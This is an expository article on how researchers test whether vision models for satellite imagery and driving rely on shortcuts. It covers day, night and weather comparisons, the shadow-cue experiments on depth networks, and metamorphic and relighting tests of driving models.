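Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of satellite images, and adapt it to a particular task. *REOBench* (2025) tested a range of these models on six tasks, using twelve kinds of image corruption that changed either the image's appearance or its geometry. Performance fell significantly, although models also trained on text were more robust.

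Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *RSPDBench*, point out that generic corruptions don't represent the defects in real satellite products, which can include noise, poorly aligned color bands and errors in brightness. They simulated such defects using the published specifications of the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites, and tested seven foundation-model entries and two conventionally trained models on five datasets. Defects often did more harm together than alone. In the worst case, a chain of defects lowered performance by 38 percentage points more than the most harmful of them did alone.

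Both benchmarks measure how models handle degraded and unfamiliar images, and *RSPDBench* covers faults in the image product more than weather. A drop in the overall score is not enough to tell whether a model has learned a shortcut. Suppose a fire detector had learned that hazy images usually show fires. Adding haze to every test image would produce false alarms, but it might also help the detector find more of the real fires, and the overall score would not separate the two effects.

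## Day, night and rain in driving datasets

Many driving datasets record the time of day and the weather, so researchers often compare a model's accuracy by day, at night, and in rain, fog or snow. Accuracy usually falls at night. Reliance on a shortcut could cause this drop, but so could darkness hiding objects or a shortage of night images in the training data. Night scenes also contain fewer people and vehicles, and annotators find dark images harder to label.

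### Camera and lidar at night

Caesar and colleagues tested three detectors on nuScenes, where each had to locate ten kinds of object in three dimensions. OFT and MonoDIS use only camera images. PointPillars uses only lidar, which supplies its own light. The table compares each detector's mean average precision on some of the validation scenes with its score on all of them. Average precision combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of real objects it finds, and mean average precision is the average of this score over the ten classes.

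| Detector | Sensor | Night | Rain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | Camera | −55% | −10% | −6% |
| MonoDIS | Camera | −58% | +3% | −8% |
| PointPillars | Lidar | −36% | −6% | −1% |

The camera detector lost more than half its accuracy on the night scenes. The lidar detector lost 36 percent on the same scenes, even though darkness doesn't weaken lidar's signal, so something besides darkness must lower the scores. All the night scenes are from Singapore, but that explains little of the drop, since the detectors did almost as well on the Singapore scenes as on the whole set.

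Caesar and colleagues note that the night scenes in nuScenes have very few objects, and that objects with poor visibility are harder to annotate. Having fewer objects can lower average precision even if the detector works just as well. A labeled frame in nuScenes has 27 pedestrians and vehicles on average. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of them and also makes three false reports per frame. About 22 of its 25 reports are correct, or 88 percent. On a night street with five objects, the same detector would make four correct reports and three false ones, so only 57 percent of its reports would be correct.

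Rare classes can also have a large effect on the average score, because each of the ten classes counts equally. On the full test set, buses, motorcycles and trailers contribute 26 percent of PointPillars's score. If those three classes were so scarce at night that the detector scored zero on them, its average would fall by about a quarter even if it found cars just as well.

The lidar result allows a rough estimate of how much darkness itself lowered the camera detectors' scores. At night, PointPillars, which uses lidar, kept 64 percent of its score, while the camera detectors OFT and MonoDIS kept 45 and 42 percent. If the causes unrelated to light affected all three detectors equally, OFT and MonoDIS would also have kept 64 percent in good light. Darkness would then have lowered that remaining score by 30 percent for OFT and 34 percent for MonoDIS, which is a large loss but much smaller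 than their total losses of 55 and 58 percent.

The assumption of equal effects may be wrong because the detectors have different strengths. On the test set, MonoDIS scored 24.5 on bicycles and PointPillars 1.1, while PointPillars was much better at finding cars and pedestrians. If the night scenes had plenty of cars but few bicycles, MonoDIS's score would drop more than PointPillars's on those scenes, regardless of the lighting.

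Even the performance loss that darkness causes isn't evidence of a shortcut, because degraded images or unfamiliarity with night scenes could also explain it. Comparing cameras with lidar rules out causes that affect both sensors, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from these other explanations.

### Rain and combined sensors

Rain had little effect on the three detectors' performance, and MonoDIS performed slightly better in rain. This may be partly because the rain label requires only drops on the windshield.

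Later work found that rain was a bigger problem for lidar. In rain, the camera-and-lidar detector in *BEVFusion* (2022) had a mean average precision 10.7 points higher than that of CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector. This closed the gap between rainy and sunny scenes. *SemanticBEVFusion* (2022) reports a similar advantage of 8.9 points over lidar alone. Comparing two detectors on the same rainy scenes is more informative than comparing one detector in rain and sunshine, because the objects and any annotation errors are the same for both.

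*BEVFusion* also tests map segmentation, in which a model labels road features such as crossings and walkways. A camera-only version did much better than CenterPoint on the whole dataset, but it did much worse at night. Crossings are no rarer at night, so this is better evidence than the detection scores that darkness itself harms camera models.

Another way to keep the objects the same is to cover the sensors artificially. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) does this with nuScenes, using patterns from a dataset of dirty camera lenses. Emptier streets then can't explain a lower score, but both degraded input and unfamiliarity could contribute to it, since the patterns are new to models trained on clean images.

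### Twenty-five combinations of road and weather

In nuScenes, location changes along with lighting. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) uses a dataset that largely avoids this problem. A car with five cameras recorded four routes (campus, highway, residential and rural), each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. The campus route was also recorded in good light, making 25 scenarios. The researchers labeled 30 images from each scenario by hand, marking 3,169 objects in total.

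The table shows average scores over the four routes for YOLOv8, a fast detector of the kind that could run in a car, and for two larger models, Co-DETR and SAM3. The scores are a strict version of mean average precision, in which 100 is perfect.

| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
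| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |

All three models did worst with no light. The other conditions differed much less, and SAM3's best average was in fog.

The route mattered more than the weather or light for two of the three models. YOLOv8's averages varied by 14 points across conditions and by 19 points across routes, from 24.3 on the highway to 43.6 on rural roads. For SAM3, the ranges were 16 and 18 points. Co-DETR varied more with the condition, mainly because it did badly in the dark. If a dataset had only sunny rural roads and dark highways, YOLOv8's scores on the two would differ by 36 points. On rural roads alone, the gap between direct sunlight and no light was 21 points.

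Some of the results are hard to explain as effects of weather. On the campus route, SAM3 scored 49.6 in good light, 51.7 with no light and 68.9 in fog. Fog surely doesn't make cars easier to find. With only 30 images per scenario, chance could explain much of the difference. Another possible reason is that the annotators labeled only objects they could identify. A distant car hidden by fog is missing from the labels, so a detector isn't penalized for missing it, as it would be in clear air.

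Gohari and colleagues then used SAM3 to automatically label their remaining images, about 155,000, and trained YOLOv8 further on these labels. YOLOv8's average score rose from 34.2 to 50.2. The largest gains were 32.7 points on residential streets in direct sunlight and 28.7 points on the highway in fog.

These gains show that many of the objects YOLOv8 had missed were visible enough to detect. The gains could have come from training on more bad weather, or from training on images from the same cameras and routes as the test images. Some of the new training images were probably taken within seconds of a test image and showed the same vehicles. Training a second copy on images from only one condition would have helped to separate the effect of the weather from that of the cameras and places.

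### ACDC

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) deals with hidden objects differently, by pairing each image taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with an image of roughly the same place in normal conditions. The team drove the same routes in Switzerland in both kinds of conditions and used GPS to match the images. Annotators assigned the pixels of 4,006 adverse-condition images to 19 classes, such as road, sky and person.

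The annotators first labeled what they could recognize in the adverse image alone. Then they looked at the normal view and the surrounding video, and filled in or corrected the rest. The labels could therefore include objects hidden by fog or darkness, and the dataset records which pixels the annotators couldn't identify without help. The dataset originally had no labels for the normal views, as *BTSeg* (2023) mentions, so researchers could not compare a model's scores on the two images of a pair.

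The usual score is mean intersection over union. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels the network labels correctly, divided by the number that belong to the class or were given its label. The score is the average over all classes. Sakaridis and colleagues trained the network DeepLabv3+ separately on each condition and tested it on all of them. Each column of the table corresponds to one training set, starting with Cityscapes, which contains images of city streets in clear daytime weather.

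| Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Training on night images raised the night score from 25.0 to 59.2, so the images were bright enough for a network to interpret. Part of the gain came from training on images from the same camera and country as the test images. The network trained on rain images from that camera and country scored 46.0 at night. The 13-point gap between these two networks is a better estimate than the full 34-point gain of what a network loses by never training on dark images.

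Cityscapes has no night images, so the network trained on it can't have learned to associate darkness with a label. But it may have learned cues that exist only in daylight, such as a bright sky or the shadow under a car. The sky results fit this explanation. DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 44.2 on sky across ACDC when trained on Cityscapes and 92.5 when trained on ACDC. Whether a bright sky counts as a shortcut depends partly on the definition, because the brightness is a property of the object being labelled.

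Sakaridis and colleagues also noticed that the night-trained network did better in other conditions than the other networks did at night. They concluded that what a network learns at night transfers better. However, night images are harder for every network. At night, the fog, rain and snow networks scored 18, 13 and 21 points below the night network. In fog, rain and snow, the night network scored 10, 18 and 21 points below the networks trained on those conditions. By this measure, the networks differ little in how well they transfer.

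The record of unreadable pixels helps measure degradation. Under a second scoring method, a network can mark pixels as uncertain and gets credit for doing so where the annotators had needed help. With perfect marking, the night-trained network's score rose from 59.2 to 67.1 at night, and the rain-trained network's from 73.5 to 75.0 in rain. The gap between them shrank from 14 points to 8, so pixels that people couldn't read on their own account for almost half of the original gap.

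### How scores on night and bad weather have changed

Researchers have long tried to adapt daytime models without paying for labels on difficult images. In *Dark Model Adaptation*, Dai and Van Gool (2018) started with a network trained on Cityscapes that scored 35.2 on 50 night images. They had the network label images from early twilight, trained it further on those labels, and repeated this with two later stages of twilight. Its score on the night images rose to 41.6. Using all the twilight images in one step gave only 39.1, probably because the daytime network made more mistakes on the darker ones.

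ACDC became a standard test for such methods. The table gives scores on ACDC's test images for methods that used labels from Cityscapes but none from ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues collected the scores in the first two rows, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the rest in *ICM*.

| Year of result | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No adaptation (DeepLabv2) | 38.0 |
| 2021 | FDA | 45.7 |
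| 2022 | DAFormer | 55.4 |
| 2022 | HRDA | 68.0 |
| 2023 | MIC | 70.4 |
| 2024 | CoDA | 72.6 |
| 2025 | WA2Net | 73.8 |
| 2026 | ICM | 75.7 |

HRNet, the best network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC's own labels in 2021, scored 75.0. Some of the later progress came from better general-purpose image encoders. Li and colleagues built on MIC but replaced its encoder with the newer DINOv3, and their own technique added only 1.3 to 2.0 points to that combination. Adaptation methods have also improved. *Ultra* (2026), which builds on HRDA, reports 73.0.

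Networks without adaptation also lose less than they used to. In 2021, HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes but 35.3 on ACDC. A network in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 81.9 on Cityscapes and 61.9 on ACDC. A newer network could not detect objects that fog or darkness had completely hidden, so most of the early gap must have had other causes. The most likely cause is unfamiliarity with bad weather, because the adaptation methods work by giving networks unlabeled images of it.

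Night scores have improved less than the average suggests. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) trained a fairly small network on ACDC's labels and scored 78.6 in rain and 64.6 at night. HRNet had scored 77.7 and 65.3 five years earlier. Leta and colleagues point out that fog, rain and snow tend to change an image's red, green and blue values together, while night adds sensor noise and uneven artificial light. Dark images also contain less fine detail.

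Li and colleagues suspect that their method, too, is less effective on very dark images, where it can be hard to tell sky from vegetation. It scored 77.4 for sky, compared with 95.6 for WA2Net, although its overall score was higher. The gains came mainly from fog and snow.

### Testing the direction of errors

If a model relies on a shortcut, we can predict which mistakes it will make as well as how many. Suppose buses outnumber trucks nine to one in a training set's night images, but the two are equally common by day. A detector that relies on darkness will mistake trucks for buses at night more often than the reverse. If it mislabels 30 percent of trucks as buses and 10 percent of buses as trucks at night, the difference is 20 percentage points. If the daytime figures are 12 and 10 percent, the difference is only 2 points. The difference is therefore 18 points larger at night, and it favors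 buses, the more common vehicle in the night training images.

Subtracting the daytime figure matters because a detector may favor a class that is common at all hours. The test should also include only vehicles that people can easily identify, because when a vehicle is barely visible, guessing the class more common at night may be the best any detector can do.

*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) developed a test of this kind for segmentation. The researchers trained networks to outline and name land birds and water birds, or cats and dogs, in images where the background matched the label either 50 or 95 percent of the time. The test images had every combination of animal and background. The researchers then sorted each animal's pixels by whether the network had named them correctly, given them the other animal's name or treated them as background.

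With the stronger correlation, a ResNet-50 network labeled 12.6 percent of the birds' pixels as the wrong bird, up from 5.7 percent. The share it missed rose only from 2.6 to 4.0 percent. The network could still find the birds, so poor visibility can't explain most of the additional errors. An overall score would have fallen whether the network mislabeled the birds or missed them, without showing which had happened.

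This test would suit driving data, but the main driving comparisons, by Caesar, Sakaridis, Gohari, Li, Leta and their colleagues, only measure how scores change with the conditions. They don't check whether wrong predictions tend to be the labels that were common under each condition in training. Five studies are too few to show how rare such tests are in driving research.

Another direct test is to count false detections on the same empty road when it is wet and when it is dry. If a detector has learned that a pair of bright spots at night means a car, headlights reflected in a wet road could make it report a car that isn't there. Gohari and colleagues included some images without target objects, partly to test for false detections, but average precision combines these errors with missed objects.

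One ACDC result would be worth examining this way. The network trained and tested on night images scored only 8.3 on trucks, while the networks for fog, rain and snow scored between 61.7 and 69.3. The night network may have had too few trucks to learn from, but a network trained on all four conditions would also have learned from trucks in the daytime images. If that network recognized trucks in rain but labeled clearly lit trucks as buses at night, and the night training images contained many more buses than trucks, a shortcut would be a likely explanation.

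## Changing the light or weather in an image and watching the output

Day and night images usually differ in their streets and traffic as well as their light. If a researcher changes only the light in a daytime image, the street, the traffic and the correct labels stay the same, so any change in the model's output must come from the edit. A counterfactual edit like this is therefore stronger evidence than a comparison between conditions, provided it changes only one thing.

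It isn't always clear why an edit changed the output, because darkening a photo can also degrade it or make it unlike the model's training images. The most informative edits leave the object in plain view and change something beside it. Ideally, removing a cue makes the model miss an object it had detected, and adding the cue makes it detect an object it had missed.

### A fridge on the road

*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (Van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) uses edits of this kind to study MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance to every point in a single photo. MonoDepth was trained on KITTI's dry daytime driving scenes.

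A network could estimate the distance *Z* to a car in two ways. If it has learned how tall cars are, it can use *Z* = *fH*/*h*, where *H* is the car's real height, *h* is its height in the image and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Or it can use *Z* = *fY*/*y*, where *Y* is the camera's height above a flat road and *y* is the distance in the image from the horizon down to where the car meets the road. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 meters up, a car that meets the road 50 pixels below the horizon is 21 meters away. Both methods give the same answer in ordinary photos, so you can't tell from accuracy on a test set which one a network uses.

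To separate the effects of a car's size and its vertical position in the image, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others, at up to three times their original distance. In one set of images, the car became smaller and moved up toward the horizon, as it would in reality. In another it moved but kept its size, and in a third it shrank but stayed in place. MonoDepth still estimated the distance fairly well when only the position changed, but its estimate didn't change when only the size did. In the conference version of the paper, three other networks gave the same result.

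When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road in an image, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where the objects were, even though a network that uses the point where an object meets the road shouldn't have to recognize the object.

MonoDepth relied little on color. Converting all the test images to gray raised its average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130. Painting every object in the average color of its class removed the pattern of light and dark within it and raised the error to 0.244. When the researchers then erased a car's interior, MonoDepth still detected the car, but when they erased the bottom edge, it detected the car's two sides as separate thin objects.

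They suspected that the network relied on the dark strip of shadow under a car, which almost every car in KITTI has. To test this, they pasted a shape onto 60 backgrounds and varied the brightness and thickness of its bottom edge. With a completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the network's distance estimate differed by less than 10 percent on average from its estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge didn't work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. They then added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, and MonoDepth detected both, though it found the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

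This experiment largely rules out image degradation and unfamiliarity as explanations for the missed fridge. The fridge was in plain view, so MonoDepth had not missed it because of degradation. It was unfamiliar, since KITTI has no fridges on the road, but adding a shadow supplied the missing cue and made the network detect the fridge without making it any more familiar.

Van Dijk and de Croon ran the edge and shadow tests only on MonoDepth, and the fridge and dog are demonstrations that cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a page from the researchers' own laboratory, attributes the misses to a lack of contrast with the road and suggests adding low-contrast conditions to the training set. But the failure of the white edge implies that darkness mattered as well as contrast, so low-contrast images would help mainly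 if they included objects with no dark strip beneath them.

The shadow is also a less arbitrary cue than the clouds in the tank story. A car blocks light from the whole sky, so the ground under it is usually dark even on an overcast day, and a network that relies on this dark area will do well in daylight. The correlation weakens at night, when the light comes from street lamps and headlights.

### Cars that vanish at night

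Saunders, Vogiatzis and Manso (2023), in *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, tried to make depth networks work in bad weather without collecting new images. They generated copies of KITTI's daytime images with rain, fog, dawn, dusk and night, including combinations such as rain and fog at night. They also made copies with snow on the ground, blur, noise and other faults. They added rain and fog with a program that simulates how light scatters, and changed the time of day with CoMoGAN, a network that repaints an image to look like it was taken at another hour.

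The Robust-Depth method uses the fact that weather doesn't change how far away anything is. During training, the network estimates depth for both the original image and its edited copy. For each pixel, the estimate that better predicts the neighboring video frames becomes the target for the other.

The table compares Robust-Depth with Monodepth2, an ordinary network of the same design. Each score is the average error as a fraction of the true distance.

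| Test images | Monodepth2 | Robust-Depth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, unedited | 0.115 | 0.115 | none |
| KITTI, generated weather and other faults | 0.249 | 0.133 | −47% |
| Cityscapes, synthetic dense fog | 0.208 | 0.160 | −23% |
| DrivingStereo, real rain | 0.245 | 0.199 | −19% |
| nuScenes, real night | 0.397 | 0.355 | −11% |
| DrivingStereo, real fog | 0.143 | 0.140 | −2% |

The error fell by almost half on images from the generators used in training, but by much less in real weather. Saunders and colleagues point out that the real fog and rain were light, which left less room for improvement. That can't explain the small gain at night, where the errors were largest. A version of Robust-Depth built on a newer network reduced the night error to 0.276, which is still high.

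The researchers noticed that vehicles disappeared from the depth maps in dark scenes, both with their method and with the best earlier ones. They suspect that the networks relied on the shadow under the vehicle, which is an unreliable cue at night. CoMoGAN's night images, though realistic, still had some of the shadow under the cars, so a network trained on them could keep relying on it and do well on generated nights. The researchers suggest making harsher night images with no trace of the shadow.

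This explanation fits the MonoDepth experiments, but Saunders and colleagues did not test it, and the cars may instead have been too dark to see. Erasing the shadows under cars in daytime images would be an informative test, since the cars would stay clearly visible. If Robust-Depth missed those cars too, the missing shadow would be a likely cause of its failures at night. Adding shadows to the night images would be a poor test, because a shadow hardly shows on a black road.

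### Depth models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the shadow experiment on depth models from 2025 and 2026. Related tests give some reasons to expect a different result, but they are not conclusive.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine depth models on computer-generated scenes, where they could change one property and keep everything else the same. They made 13,693 variations of 38 scenes, each with a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. Some variations added or removed lamps, or changed the strength or color of the light. Others changed materials, moved an object or turned the camera.

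For each kind of change, they measured how much a model's error varied. Changing the lighting was among the least disruptive, with an average instability of 0.18. The figure was 0.35 for partly covering the object and 0.42 for rotating the camera around its line of sight. It was highest, at 0.55, when they changed the focal length and moved the camera to keep the object the same size in the image. MonoDepth had similar difficulty with camera changes, as it only partly corrected for a tilted camera.

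The low figure for lighting doesn't rule out that models rely on shadows under objects. Nugent and colleagues changed the light sources but didn't specifically remove the dark area where an object meets the ground. They also rescaled each prediction to fit the true depths of the object's own pixels before scoring it, so a model that got a chair's shape right but placed it twice as far away could still score well.

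Many current models also differ in design from MonoDepth, a convolutional network that builds up its output from small patches of the image. They use transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. In *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation*, Fischer, Ødegård and colleagues cite earlier evidence that convolutional depth networks rely more on texture and transformers more on shape, so the shadow finding might not transfer. They blacked out parts of 110 underwater photos and measured how this changed the depth maps of two transformer models, Depth Anything v1 and v2. The estimate for a region depended on the region itself and the rest of the scene. However, underwater photos have no cars on roads, so this result provides little evidence about the shadow.

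Researchers have studied other depth cues more directly in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that many of these models use vertical position as a shortcut for depth, as MonoDepth did. Unlike MonoDepth, they also use apparent size. One test kept two objects at fixed distances and gradually enlarged the farther one while shrinking the nearer one, until the farther one was larger. Models that relied on size did worse as the farther object grew.

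*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies the same two cues with both an edit and a comparison. In rendered scenes, the researchers could set size, position and depth separately. In real photographs, they could only sort pairs of objects by whether a cue agreed with the measured depth, so other properties of the scene might have differed between the two groups.

Two benchmarks include light and shadow among their depth cues. *DepthCues* (2024) measures how well pretrained vision models can pick up each of six cues, and *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (2026) uses images that contain only one or two of nine cues at a time. Both can show that a model can use shading, but not whether it would overlook a clearly visible object that lacked a shadow.

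### Metamorphic testing

Van Dijk and de Croon designed their edits to answer one question about one network. Software engineers use a more routine procedure called metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. For instance, a tester may not know the sine of 1.2 but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.2. If a program gives different answers for the two, at least one is wrong.

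To test a driving model, the tester runs it on a road image and records the output, such as a steering angle. The tester then changes the image in a way that shouldn't affect the correct output, for example by adding rain, and runs the model again. If the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance, the pair counts as a violation. After repeating this on thousands of images, the tester reports the number of violations or, preferably, the share of images that produced one.

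*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to three steering models from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. It used nine transformations, including changes of brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, fog and rain. It changed brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It created fog and rain by combining Photoshop filters.

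Tian and colleagues began with the rule that the steering angle must not change at all, but this would have flagged many harmless differences. They replaced it with

(*θ̂* − *θ*ₜ)² ≤ *λ* · MSE

Here *θ̂* is the labeled steering angle, *θ*ₜ is the model's angle for the transformed image, and MSE is the model's average squared error on the original images. The tester chooses *λ*. If the MSE is 4 square degrees and *λ* = 5, the rule allows an error of up to √20, or about 4.5 degrees. With *λ* = 1 the limit would be 2 degrees, and the model would probably exceed it on many of the original images too. A large *λ* avoids such false alarms but misses real faults. The rule also requires a label for every image, which gives up one of the method's advantages.

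*DeepRoad* (2018) went back to comparing the model with itself, counting a violation when the steering angles for the original and transformed images differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), DeepRoad's developers argued that drawing lines over a photo doesn't simulate rain and that blending in a smoke pattern doesn't simulate fog. They instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on YouTube videos to turn ordinary road images into snowy or rainy ones.

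The table shows the number of violations for three models from the Udacity competition.

| Weather and model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
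| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so accuracy on ordinary images did not predict stability. The number of violations also depends heavily on the tolerance. In snow, Chauffeur has seven times as many violations with a 10-degree limit as with a 40-degree one.

Autumn's results in rain look suspicious. All 5,279 of its violations exceeded 40 degrees, although *DeepTest* gives 25 degrees in either direction as the maximum steering angle in the Udacity data. *DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn did badly because it doesn't use information from earlier in the drive. The generated images may instead have disrupted Autumn's first step, which computes how pixels move from one frame to the next. *DeepRoad*'s GAN transformed each frame separately, and Saunders and colleagues warn that GAN-made weather is inconsistent between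 frames. If the generated rain flickered, Autumn would have received a false record of the car's motion. Real rain might have affected it much less.

The generator may also have changed more than the weather. All the snowy training images came from a single YouTube video, and all the rainy ones from another. Nothing in the training distinguished weather from other differences between the two sets. If the snow video also had a different kind of road, a different camera or duller light, the GAN could have transferred those as well.

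As with detection errors, the direction of the changes would help distinguish a shortcut from general instability. Suppose most of the rainy images in a model's training data came from a road that bends left. If the model had learned to associate rain with steering left, adding rain would shift its steering angles to the left on all kinds of road. If rain only made its steering less stable, the changes would probably go both ways and average out near zero. Testers could report the average signed change along with the count without running more tests.

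A model can also pass the test without being accurate. One that always steers straight ahead never violates the relation, and neither does one that makes the same mistake in every kind of weather. Metamorphic testing therefore complements an accuracy test but can't replace it.

### Newer generators and simulators

Most newer versions of the method use diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To edit a photo, the program adds some noise to it, and the model then removes the noise while following a text prompt such as "heavy snow". A strength setting controls how much noise the program adds. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) used such edits to create new conditions from a driving system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work.

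*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) combines a diffusion model with recordings from a driving simulator, including crashes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It tests DAVE-2, a small steering network, and sets the diffusion model's strength to 0.2. This low setting helps keep the road and lane markings in place, which the test requires, but it also limits how much the light can change, making night scenes less convincing.

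People who look at generated tests often find them unconvincing. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses language models to write and run metamorphic tests, had people rate 118 generated driving cases. They rated 64.5 percent above neutral and the other 35.5 percent neutral or worse. Their complaints included blurry, unnaturally smooth images. The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so the share of invalid images is uncertain.

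Invalid images can account for most of the failures a test finds. Suppose 355 of 1,000 generated images are invalid, and a model violates the relation on 40 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. The test would report about 206 violations, 142 of them from invalid images. A developer who tried to fix all 206 would spend most of the effort on problems caused by the image generator.

Some testers search for failures instead of sampling transformations at random. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the smallest set of changes that makes a model's answer wrong. The algorithm found more failures than random search in both models tested, CLIP and BLIP. This is useful for finding faults, but its failure rate isn't an estimate of how often the model would fail in use, because the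 algorithm selects images on which the model fails.

Choosing a tolerance also remains a problem. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which covers five robot models and 1,864 starting cases, lists the choice of threshold as a threat to its validity. Reporting violations at several thresholds, as *DeepRoad* did, shows readers how much the result depends on that choice.

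### Moving the sun

*Neural Lighting Simulation for Urban Scenes* (Pun, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes LightSim, a system that reconstructs a street in three dimensions from the cameras and lidar of a passing car, then renders it under a different sky. Unlike a generator that repaints an image, LightSim has an explicit record of where the sun is and which objects block it.

LightSim first learns the shape and base color of the street, and of each moving vehicle separately, from the recorded images and distances. It then estimates the original lighting by stitching the camera images into a panorama, filling in the parts of the sky outside the cameras' view, and converting the result into a dome of light with a sun of realistic brightness. If the recording includes location and time, LightSim calculates the sun's direction from them. Ordinary graphics software can then use the shapes and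 lighting to calculate where shadows would fall under the old sky and a new one. A neural network uses these renderings to produce a realistic version of the original video in the new light.

LightSim allows an experimenter to move the sun, change its brightness or edit the shadows without changing the traffic. This would be close to an ideal test for a model that might have learned the angle of shadows, as in Whitby's version of the tank story. The researchers demonstrated LightSim on PandaSet, which has more than 100 driving scenes. They used its images mainly to train perception models, whose performance improved, and did not use it to look for shortcuts.

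LightSim has limits as a test of lighting. It assigns standard materials to all objects instead of measuring their actual materials, so reflections may be wrong. Its dome of light suits outdoor scenes by day but is less suited to night streets, where light comes from lamps and headlights within the scene. LightSim would also leave a dark area under every car wherever the sun moved, because the car would still block light from the sky. A depth network that relied on this dark area could pass all of these relighting tests.

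### DRIVE-C and corruptions that hide the object

A simpler approach is to apply the same corruptions to every clip at measured strengths. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) does this with ten clips of about four seconds each, recorded from a car in Michigan on two days in April 2026. A program applied 12 kinds of corruption to each clip at five levels of severity, producing 600 corrupted clips. Four kinds imitate weather or glare (fog, rain, snow and lens flare), and the others include low light, blur, a partly covered lens, sensor noise and wrong exposure. Every corrupted frame lines up pixel by pixel with its clean original, and the dataset includes the settings for each corruption.

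The alignment makes DRIVE-C suitable for metamorphic testing. It has no labels for vehicles or pedestrians, but labels for the 1,280 clean frames would also apply to the 76,800 corrupted ones, since nothing moves between versions. The dataset has only ten scenes, one per clip. All three night clips show city streets under cloud, so comparisons between versions of one clip are more reliable than comparisons between day and night clips.

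Aher also provides a score for the camera's health in each clip, which falls as the corruption becomes more severe. A baseline network predicted this score poorly from the images, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was high for underexposure (0.77) but not for sensor noise (−0.16). The program calculates the true score from the severity setting, so the score measures how strong the corruption is, not how much it would harm a particular driving model.

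At high severity, most of these corruptions hide objects, so the test measures how well a detector handles degraded images. The mildest level, which Aher describes as barely perceptible, is more useful for finding shortcuts. If a detector misses a person at that level, poor visibility is unlikely to be the reason, though unfamiliar pixel patterns could be.

False detections are more revealing than misses here too. A detector that reports extra cars whenever a program adds fog may have learned that fog and cars go together. The tester would have to check that the added rain streaks or noise didn't look like the reported object. If the detector has learned to link the weather with the object, a different corruption of similar strength, such as blur, should not produce the same false reports.

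### Checking the edit itself

When an edit changes only a small part of an image, a program can confirm that the rest is untouched. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests how driving models react to hazards inserted in their path, automatically checks that each edited image differs from the original only at the inserted object and its shadow. Deciding which parts of the object should be hidden behind other things is harder. The researchers estimated depth with Depth Anything V2, but because those estimates can be wrong, they also required lidar evidence of something closer before hiding a large area. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that one type of mistake in this step affected fewer than 3 percent of the views. Finding no such mistakes in 100 random images would support a bound of that size.

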